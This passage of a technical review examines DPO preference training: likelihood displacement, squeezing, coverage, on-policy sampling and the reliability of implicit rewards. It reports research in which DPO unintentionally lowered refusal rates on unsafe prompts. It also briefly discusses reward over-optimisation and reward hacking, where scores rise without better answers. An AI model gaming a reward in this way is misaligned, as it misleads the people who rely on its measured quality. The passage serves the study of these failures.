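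*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradients for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on the UltraFeedback test set. The inner product g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² was negative for 81.7%. For the other 18.3%, a small step on the pair would not lower the probability of the rejected response, and so could not lower that of the chosen response either. These figures imply that a first step on a pair would lower the probability of its chosen response for at most about 53% of pairs. After DPO training, the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses had both fallen on the test set, so displacement also affects pairs outside the training data.

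Yang and colleagues attribute displacement to the similarity of the two responses. In one of their examples, both responses read "Female." Such a pair cannot cause displacement, because identical responses have identical gradients and the DPO update is therefore zero. In their other, more plausible example, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and one adds that he is the protagonist.

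### How probability reaches the opposite meaning

Razin and colleagues produced displacement in a very small setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the starting and lowest values of each probability, averaged over ten prompts.

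| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes, yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes, yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes | – |
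| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Some of the tokens that gained probability were the chosen word with a space in front, which the model treats as a separate token. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability also moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or tokens, or to the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results without the initial fine-tuning.

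Razin and colleagues base their explanation on a language model's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has a vector W_z, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product W_z·h. They treat h and the unembeddings as parameters that training can change directly. A DPO step then moves h along W_w − W_l, the direction from the rejected token's unembedding to the chosen token's. This changes the logit of any other token z in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l).

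Suppose "Never", "No" and "Yes" sit at −2, −1 and 1 along the direction from "Never" to "No", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along this direction, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to −1.2 for "Never", −0.2 for "No" and +1.8 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but both lose probability to "Yes". Subtracting two similar vectors removes what they have in common, so the remaining direction can reflect little of the chosen token's meaning.

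The same step also changes the unembeddings, adding a multiple of h to W_w and subtracting it from W_l. This change always raises the chosen token's probability, so the probability falls overall only if the change in h lowers it by more.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

In a longer response, each token follows its own prefix and has its own hidden embedding. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

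CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score uses the left side of the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖² > 0, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. In the exact formula, each inner product between two positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The score sets all these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets the paper tested.

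"Unintentional Unalignment" tested the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score by training on subsets of 512 preference pairs, taken from five points between the lowest and highest scores in a dataset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score exactly matched ranking them by the severity of displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen responses, for every model. Pairs with high scores sharply lowered the probabilities of chosen responses, while pairs with low scores raised them. Neither edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings identified the pairs that caused displacement.

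Length may account for part of the score's success in predicting displacement. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. This fits the gradient condition, since a longer response usually has a gradient with a larger norm, but the comparison with the two rival measures does not show how well a simple difference in length would have predicted displacement.

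Other pairs in the dataset can add to the fall in a chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues prove, for one-token responses, that this happens when the token chosen for one prompt is rejected for a similar prompt. It can also happen when the other pair involves two different tokens, because raising the probability of its chosen token takes probability from the rest.

### The squeezing effect

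Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different account, based on what happens when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 0.90, the chosen token 0.09 and the rejected token 0.01. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. If the step is small, the three probabilities change in proportion to +0.083, −0.065 and −0.018, so most of the top token's gain comes from the chosen token.

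Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a linear classifier with fixed features, the probability of the rejected token always falls and the probability of the most likely other token always rises. The effect gets stronger as the distribution becomes more peaked and as the rejected token becomes less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis and traces the squeezing to prediction errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

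This calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen token. When both pushes act on the same hidden embedding, the terms that favour likely tokens cancel. In the example, the changes in probability become −0.072 for the top token, +0.083 for the chosen one and −0.011 for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that, in Ren and Sutherland's linear setting, training on one pair of single tokens can never lower the chosen token's probability. With the hidden embedding h fixed, each token's logit depends only on its own unembedding, so the logits are independent, as in the three-response example.

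Ren and Sutherland concede that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical. They argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, which can happen once two responses diverge and their tokens follow different prefixes. This is plausible, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

Each account covers cases that the other does not. In the one-token experiments, the chosen token was the most likely one at the start, so squeezing alone would have raised its probability. Its probability fell instead, which requires the hidden embedding to move. The CHES score predicts which pairs make their chosen responses less likely, but not where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for where it goes in long responses, but say the formula is hard to interpret in general.

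Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probabilities of chosen responses, rejected responses, paraphrases and irrelevant text all declined. But the summed log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). The next-token distributions therefore became much sharper, as expected from squeezing. However, these top tokens do not form a single response, because each is conditioned on the preceding text of the chosen response and not on the earlier top tokens. Sharpening alone is also weak evidence for squeezing, since the exact RLHF optimum is sharp too when β is small.

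### Changing the training to test the explanations

If unlikely rejected responses cause squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. The probabilities of other responses fell more slowly, and those of the most likely tokens rose less. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The changes in probability match the prediction, although the extra fine-tuning data could also have improved the responses in other ways.

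DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with a DPO step, this changes the average chosen log-probability by 1 − f times a weighted average of g_w·g_l. Since this average was positive on UltraFeedback, they expected chosen responses to become more likely than under DPO, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses to be smaller. They observed both effects when they trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B. The result supports the view that the rejected response's gradient can lower the chosen response's probability, but it doesn't distinguish squeezing from the hidden-embedding account, because both operate through that gradient.

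Adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen response is an even less informative test of why its probability fell. Razin and colleagues show that the term contributes a multiple of ‖g_w‖² to the chosen response's change, which pushes its probability up regardless of the cause. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that the chosen reward stayed roughly flat, but did not include a run without the term.

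Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, connect displacement to the fact that the loss doesn't directly constrain uncompared responses. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the compared responses. Each compared response adds t log t times its reference probability to the penalty, where t = π/π_ref. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. If some uncompared response has at least as high a reward as the compared ones, every optimum of this objective cuts the compared responses to 37% of their reference probabilities or less. This identifies solutions with displacement but doesn't show that training will find them, because the loss also permits other solutions.

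Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The probability of chosen responses still fell on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. DPO's win rate against the original model dropped from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%.

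The comparison is not a clean test of the theory, because both methods used β = 0.01. To reach u = 1 by lowering only the rejected response's log-probability, DPO has to reduce it by 100, while SquaredPO needs a reduction of only about 3.4 because its effective β grows as a response becomes less likely. SquaredPO therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference, which could by itself explain both the smaller displacement and the steadier win rate.

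### When a falling likelihood does harm

The RLHF objective can require the average log-probability of chosen responses to fall. In the running example with responses A, B and C, suppose labelers compare each pair equally often. The RLHF optimum then raises this average by 0.38 at β = 1 but lowers it by 4.3 at β = 0.1, even with a tabular policy and unlimited data. The average falls at β = 0.1 because labelers usually choose B over A, but the optimum moves nearly all of B's probability to C, which is better still.

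In their token-level paper, Rafailov and colleagues gave another reason to expect the probabilities of chosen responses to fall. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, log(π_θ/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive. If fine-tuning has made the reference policy match the distribution of chosen responses, their average log-probability cannot rise during DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) overstates this kind of argument by summarising it as showing that a fall is inevitable. The reference policy rarely matches the chosen responses exactly, and training on Razin and colleagues' pairs with low CHES scores raised the probabilities of chosen responses.

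Some reported cases of displacement are also milder than Razin and colleagues' definition requires. *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, reports displacement under DPO when the chosen reward rose early and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. A chosen reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference policy, so this case does not meet the definition.

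Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They think displacement is often benign for open-ended requests, because these usually have many good answers and DPO has often improved general instruction-following. In mathematics and reasoning, only a few responses are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on these tasks.

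Razin and colleagues found that using DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. They sampled two responses per prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. More than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

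The drop in refusals came from the kinds of pairs that the theory predicts would cause it. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant responses, also reduced refusals. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate, and the increase was larger than when they trained on all the data with an added fine-tuning term. They got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

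## Which compared responses shape the result

The DPO loss includes only the compared responses, so choosing different pairs can reverse its effect, as it did for refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, for a tabular policy with an independent logit for each response, one gradient step changes each logit in proportion to how often the response appears in comparisons, multiplied by its actual win rate minus the win rate predicted from the implicit rewards. Before training, every predicted win rate is one half, so the first step raises the logits of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers the logits of those that win less than half.

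A gradient step leaves the logit of an uncompared response unchanged, but it can change the response's probability, as in the earlier three-response example. This paper and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* both state instead that the probability stays unchanged.

### How much coverage each method needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask how well the compared responses must cover other policies' responses for DPO and RLHF to succeed. They assume the compared responses come from the reference policy.

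Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π, prompt and response. Because a policy can put all its probability on any one response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most some ε.

Song and colleagues also assume bounded true rewards, Bradley–Terry preferences and accurate learning on the data. For DPO, accurate learning means that the implicit reward, after a shift that depends only on the prompt, has a mean squared error of at most δ over responses from the reference policy. With global coverage, DPO then comes within order C√δ of the best value of the KL-regularised objective. The constant C appears because an error that is small on average under the reference policy can be much larger under a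 policy that gives more probability to different responses.

Without global coverage, the same accuracy does not guarantee any level of performance. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. If the first two have rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the RLHF optimum gives them 0.73 and 0.27. Now suppose DPO's shifted implicit rewards are 0.1 too low for both responses. Its policy then gives them 0.66 and 0.24, and gives the remaining 0.10 to the third. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but the KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

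RLHF avoids this failure because its KL penalty averages over responses from the policy being trained. Any probability on the third response would make that average infinite, whereas the DPO loss averages over recorded pairs that never include it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward model gave the third response an infinite reward. They therefore assume that learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, which keeps the RLHF policy's KL divergence below 2R′/β. Partial coverage with ε = 2R′/β is then enough for a bound like DPO's. RLHF needs fresh responses from the current policy for this, but no new labels.

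For a language model, the two coverage conditions differ less than they seem to. The model gives every response some probability, so global coverage holds, but with an enormous C. Even among 24-token continuations, some response has a reference probability below 10^−112. Partial coverage barely reduces C. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it applies to all policies within 20 nats of the reference. A policy that gives 7% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of 10^−112 is only about 18 nats away.

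The bounded reward protects RLHF more directly, because it keeps the closed-form optimum from multiplying any reference probability by more than e^(2R′/β), or about 5 × 10^8 in this case. That factor is large, but the DPO loss sets no limit for uncompared responses.

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing penalty on KL divergence to DPO, using unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy at each step. On summaries of Reddit posts written by a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and judged by GPT-4, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. These results suggest that the penalty helps, although HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries.

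### What comparisons imply about other responses

Shared parameters can make up for missing comparisons. Suppose a model represents each response by one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 for three responses, and the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparing only the first two shows that each unit of the feature is worth 4.5, which correctly predicts the reward of the third. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO gives the third response a probability of about 99% and makes both compared responses less likely.

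Song and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that DPO can find the best response outside the data. The proof works only if their two reward weights are swapped, because the printed weights make the unseen response the worst. The example also shows a danger, since DPO would receive the same labels and still give the third response 99% probability if its true reward were 0.

One simulation used 100 responses with 16 features each and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO made the best response more likely even though it was not among those 50, while the average log-probability of preferred responses fell. A second simulation gave each of 500 responses its own parameter and compared only half of them. The uncompared responses again became more likely on average, but this time the training data contained no information about which of them were good.

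*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* looked for similar effects in text. For each of 64 prompts, the researchers prepared a chosen response, a rejected one, a paraphrase of the chosen one and an unrelated response. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probabilities of the chosen response and its paraphrase, lowered that of the rejected response, and barely changed that of the unrelated one. A step on all the pairs together lowered the probabilities of many chosen responses. The researchers attribute this to semantic spillover, in which the update for one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs.

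The paraphrase result is direct evidence of spillover. The batch result is less clear because the published formula sums the gradients of all 64 pairs without averaging them. The combined step could be much larger than a single-pair step, and a large step can lower a chosen response's probability even when a small one would raise it.

### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works. It starts from the claim that DPO reweights the reference policy by (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. This formula holds only if the two responses in a pair are independent, which they are not when a labeler picks the better of two samples. For responses A, B and C in the running example, the formula gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.30 and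 0.49, but the DPO loss is lowest at 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

The paper also argues that two different sets of rejected responses can have nearly the same effect if they differ only where chosen responses are rare, but this does not hold in general. Suppose a response makes up 1% of the chosen responses. If it makes up 50% of the rejected ones, the chosen-to-rejected ratio is 0.02 and DPO suppresses it. If it makes up 0.5% of them, the ratio is 2 and DPO favours it. In the formula, halving how often a response is rejected has the same effect as doubling how often it is chosen, so the theory gives no general reason for chosen responses to matter more.

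The experiments make a better case. The researchers sorted five responses to each prompt into quality tiers with a separate reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, with different combinations of tiers. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, were:

| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
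| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

The model scored 12.7% before DPO. On UltraFeedback, lowering the chosen responses from the best tier to the low tier reduced the score after DPO by 10.7 points, while raising the rejected responses from the worst tier to the high tier reduced it by only 2.9 points. Better chosen responses did not steadily improve every benchmark, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that they did. For example, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 79.3%, 78.6%, 79.5% and 80.4% as the chosen tier rose on UltraFeedback.

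Improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap between the two responses in a pair, so the researchers tried to separate these effects. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. This change necessarily improved the rejected responses too. In another test, they kept the chosen responses the same and made the rejected ones worse, which widened the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 but raised the win rate only from 28.4% to 29.2%. The tests support the claim about chosen responses for this model and these datasets.

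The importance of chosen responses is easiest to explain when they stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. The gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own responses. So if all pairs have about the same weight, the rejected responses' contributions to the update cancel on average, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Chen and Yuille get the same result for the first DPO update, and in this setting it continues to hold approximately while the implicit reward gaps remain small.

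The researchers compared this form of DPO with continued fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 37.6% and fine-tuning scored 35.8% after training on UltraFeedback, and they scored 19.0% and 18.7% after training on Open Assistant 2. The two methods were within one point of each other on all the other benchmarks, which fits the theory, although DPO had a small lead in nearly every comparison.

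The source of rejected responses may matter more than their quality. When the chosen responses were good, adding 10% on-policy data, with rejected responses from the model itself, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger effect than changing the quality tier of the rejected responses. The gain was only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were poor. Even with good chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7% after the data was added.

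### Sampling pairs from the current model

Online DPO collects new pairs during training. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy. As good responses become more likely, they also appear in more comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 1%. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum raises this to 36%. If both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, only 2% of pairs compare the better response with the worse one, compared with 46% if both come from the optimum. Even a rough first update can therefore make the next round of labels much more informative.

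Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove convergence rates for on-policy learning when the policies' log-ratios are linear in a set of features. They assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry and that the target policy belongs to this class. Their coverage coefficient C measures how much less the features vary under a poor sampling policy than under the target. If each round uses more than about C pairs from the current policy, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, and reaching an error of ε takes about C ln(1/ε) pairs in total. In the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs about C/ε² pairs.

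The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because the labels are random. Telling apart two policies whose predicted preferences differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, whichever pairs people compare. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the on-policy formula gives about 4,600 pairs, but label noise alone requires about 10,000. Offline sampling requires 10 million, because poor coverage multiplies the number of pairs that label noise requires. On-policy sampling can still have a large advantage, because it can largely remove the effect of poor coverage in its early rounds.

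Pairs that don't come from the current model can also be informative. Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that selects pairs partly by how much they reveal about the features, and show that it needs only two rounds. In their language-model experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed the off-policy version and improved steadily across rounds.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the choice of response pairs affects how fast DPO converges, even when the gradients are exact and free of label noise. Uniform sampling converges linearly, so each step multiplies the error by a constant below 1. Their online sampler converges quadratically, so the error roughly squares at each step, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. A practical version of this sampler beat standard DPO by more than 7.4% on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety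 preferences.

With on-policy sampling, labelers cannot compare a response that the model never writes. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 pairs has only a 0.2% chance of including it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this with optimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that favours actions whose value is still uncertain. The method uses the Q-function reading of DPO to build optimism into the policy's training. The paper proves that the method is sample-efficient for general model classes, as long as the current state and action determine the next state after the prompt is given, as they do in text generation.

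Online methods also differ in whether they keep the original reference policy. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the updates accumulate. With a tabular policy and exact training, t rounds at a given β produce the same policy as one round at β/t. In the running example with A, B and C, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of C to 80%, compared with 53% after one round. The effective penalty shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, which explains why repeated DPO on a simple Gaussian model converges to the highest-reward answer in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality*.

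The same paper examines best-of-K sampling, which pairs the best of K sampled responses with a single ordinary one. In the Gaussian model, this makes comparisons more informative when the policy is far from the target. Near the target, the best response varies less than an ordinary one, and the Fisher information about the policy's mean is at least a quarter lower than with two ordinary responses.

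*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a language-model test in which researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt and replaced the chosen response whenever a reward model preferred one of the samples. After two rounds, the same reward model favored the new model over one trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs in 58.6% of comparisons. The paper finds no consistent sign of reward hacking, meaning higher scores without better answers. However, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.6% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 80.5% to 77.0% on GSM8K, so the rising reward did not reflect a general improvement.

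### Improbable responses and vanishing gradients

A common argument for on-policy data is that DPO cannot learn from responses that are very unlikely under the reference policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, make this argument for models that answer questions about images. They reason that as π_ref(y_w|x) approaches zero, the chosen response's implicit reward goes to infinity, so the pair's gradient weight, σ(−u), goes to zero and the pair stops affecting training.

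In the argument, π_ref shrinks while π_θ stays fixed, but standard DPO starts with the two policies equal. Every log-ratio is therefore initially zero, and every pair has a weight of one half, whether the response has a probability of 10^−2 or 10^−200. The weight falls only as training changes the log-probabilities. At β = 0.1, it reaches 1% when the chosen response's log-probability has risen by about 46 relative to the rejected one's, whatever their starting values. The rest of the gradient does not vanish either, because unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients with respect to the logits than likely ones.

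The argument can apply when training starts from a policy other than the reference. Suppose a developer first fine-tunes on the chosen responses but keeps the older model as the reference. If fine-tuning raises a chosen response's log-probability by 60 and the rejected one's by 10, then at β = 0.1, u starts at 5 and the pair's weight starts at 0.7%. This differs from the weak gradients that Yang and colleagues described, where the weights fall only as the model learns from the pair.

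Zhang and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty prevents learning responses outside the reference policy's support. This is true if the reference probability is exactly zero, but a language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Raising a response's probability from e^−100 to 10% adds about 9.7 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of roughly 1 at β = 0.1. A large enough reward can outweigh that penalty.

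Off-policy pairs are a problem mainly because they provide little information about what the model usually writes. Suppose two responses each have a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward gap between them is 1. At β = 0.1, DPO makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. It can raise the better response to 2.2%, or lower the worse one to about one in 22 billion, which would leave the model's output practically unchanged. The loss is the same in both cases. Any effect on the model's usual responses depends on shared parameters, and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is most severe when the rejected response is already unlikely.

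Off-policy pairs can also teach the wrong distinction. If the chosen responses come from a stronger model and the rejected ones from a weaker model, the ratio π_w/π_l reflects every difference between the two sources, including length and formatting. Pairs from a single model avoid these differences, though labelers may still have biases. However, a fixed dataset that starts on-policy gradually becomes off-policy as the policy changes.

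P²-DPO generates both responses with the reference model, but from different versions of the image. For one type of pair, the chosen response comes from the image plus an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and the rejected response comes from a version with that region partly erased. On hallucination tests, the method outperformed strong baselines that used human feedback. Because it also introduced image-based contrasts and an extra calibration loss, it is unclear how much on-policy sampling contributed.

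## How well the implicit reward judges responses

Rafailov and colleagues subtitled the original DPO paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. This is correct at the exact optimum, where the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. They left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar text compared with an explicit reward model, and whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, in which a learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of responses falls.

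Three measures bear on these questions:

- Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. (The contextual preference accuracy that Wills and colleagues analyse is its population version.)
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability.
- Win rate is how often a judge prefers the responses that the model generates to those from some baseline.

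Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response in a pair a probability of 2% and the rejected one 10%, and DPO changes these to 3% and 5%. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.04 and −0.07, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the policy itself still ranks the pair incorrectly, because it is more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one. We can't tell from either ranking whether the model's output improved, because responses outside the pair now make up 92% of it, up from 88%.

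### Overcoming the reference policy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy for open models trained with DPO or RLHF. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. To find out how much of this shortfall the objective itself allows, they wrote the optimal policy in terms of α, the share of raters who prefer the chosen response:

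π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

This is the earlier formula for the optimal odds, with the reward gap written as the log odds of the preference. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 4^10, or about a million. It therefore ranks the pair correctly unless the reference model makes the rejected response more than about a million times as likely as the chosen one.

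On one dataset with several raters per pair, four tuned models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, while the formula, applied over a range of β, gave median ideal accuracies of 93% to 99%. After adjusting for length, the models' accuracies were 53% to 54% and the median ideal accuracies were 73% to 98%. The models' unadjusted accuracies fall below 50%, probably in part because people tend to choose longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

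An ideal accuracy near 100% is less informative than it looks, because it partly reflects the treatment of unanimous pairs. When raters are unanimous (α = 1), the formula gives infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues replaced α with a value slightly below one. Even α = 0.99 multiplies the odds by about 10^20 at β = 0.1, which corrects almost any ranking.

Their account of why training falls short is more solid. Let c be the reference policy's log odds in favour of the rejected response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when the implicit reward gap u reaches βc, which means that the pair's loss has to fall to

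−log σ(βc).

The loss on a pair starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.31 to correct a wrong ranking if c is 10, and to 0.009 if c is 47, the standard deviation that Yang and colleagues later found for reference log odds in a standard dataset. A run can therefore reduce its average loss substantially while correcting few rankings. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data, and when its validation loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the gap widened on pairs that were already right.

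The paper's title claims too much, because a model can learn which response people prefer, as measured by its implicit reward, while still giving that response the lower probability. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but they consider it more important in practice than reward accuracy because users receive samples from the policy. This argument is weak for long text, because both responses in the preference data usually have such small probabilities that their order hardly affects what users see.

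### Accuracy and generated text

Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in Chen and colleagues' DPO run. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. When Chen and colleagues varied the reference policy's influence in the loss, the two measures again moved together if that influence was strong and diverged if it was weak.

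*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared reward accuracy with win rates across many training runs and found little or no correlation for DPO. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was an equally poor predictor of win rates.

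Reward accuracy can rise even when the implicit reward of chosen responses does not. *Surgical Post-Training (2026)* reports that late in DPO training, the implicit reward of chosen responses stopped growing while that of rejected ones fell sharply. The paper concludes that DPO is poorly suited to reasoning tasks, which require a model to produce the correct answer, not just avoid a particular wrong one.

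The measures can also improve together. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of frontier models, describes a run that used DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Reward accuracy and the gap in implicit reward both increased. On held-out tasks, the model's average reward rose, as did its reward with multiple attempts, for every number of attempts tested. Since the training also included an SFT loss, the preference loss may not account for all of the improvement.

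### Explicit and implicit reward models

Developers also use the implicit reward directly, for example to label new pairs in later rounds of DPO. Its accuracy on new text is what matters for this use, and the natural baseline is an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on held-out data from the same source and on data from other sources. On the held-out data, the two kinds were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. They report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The implicit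 model also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

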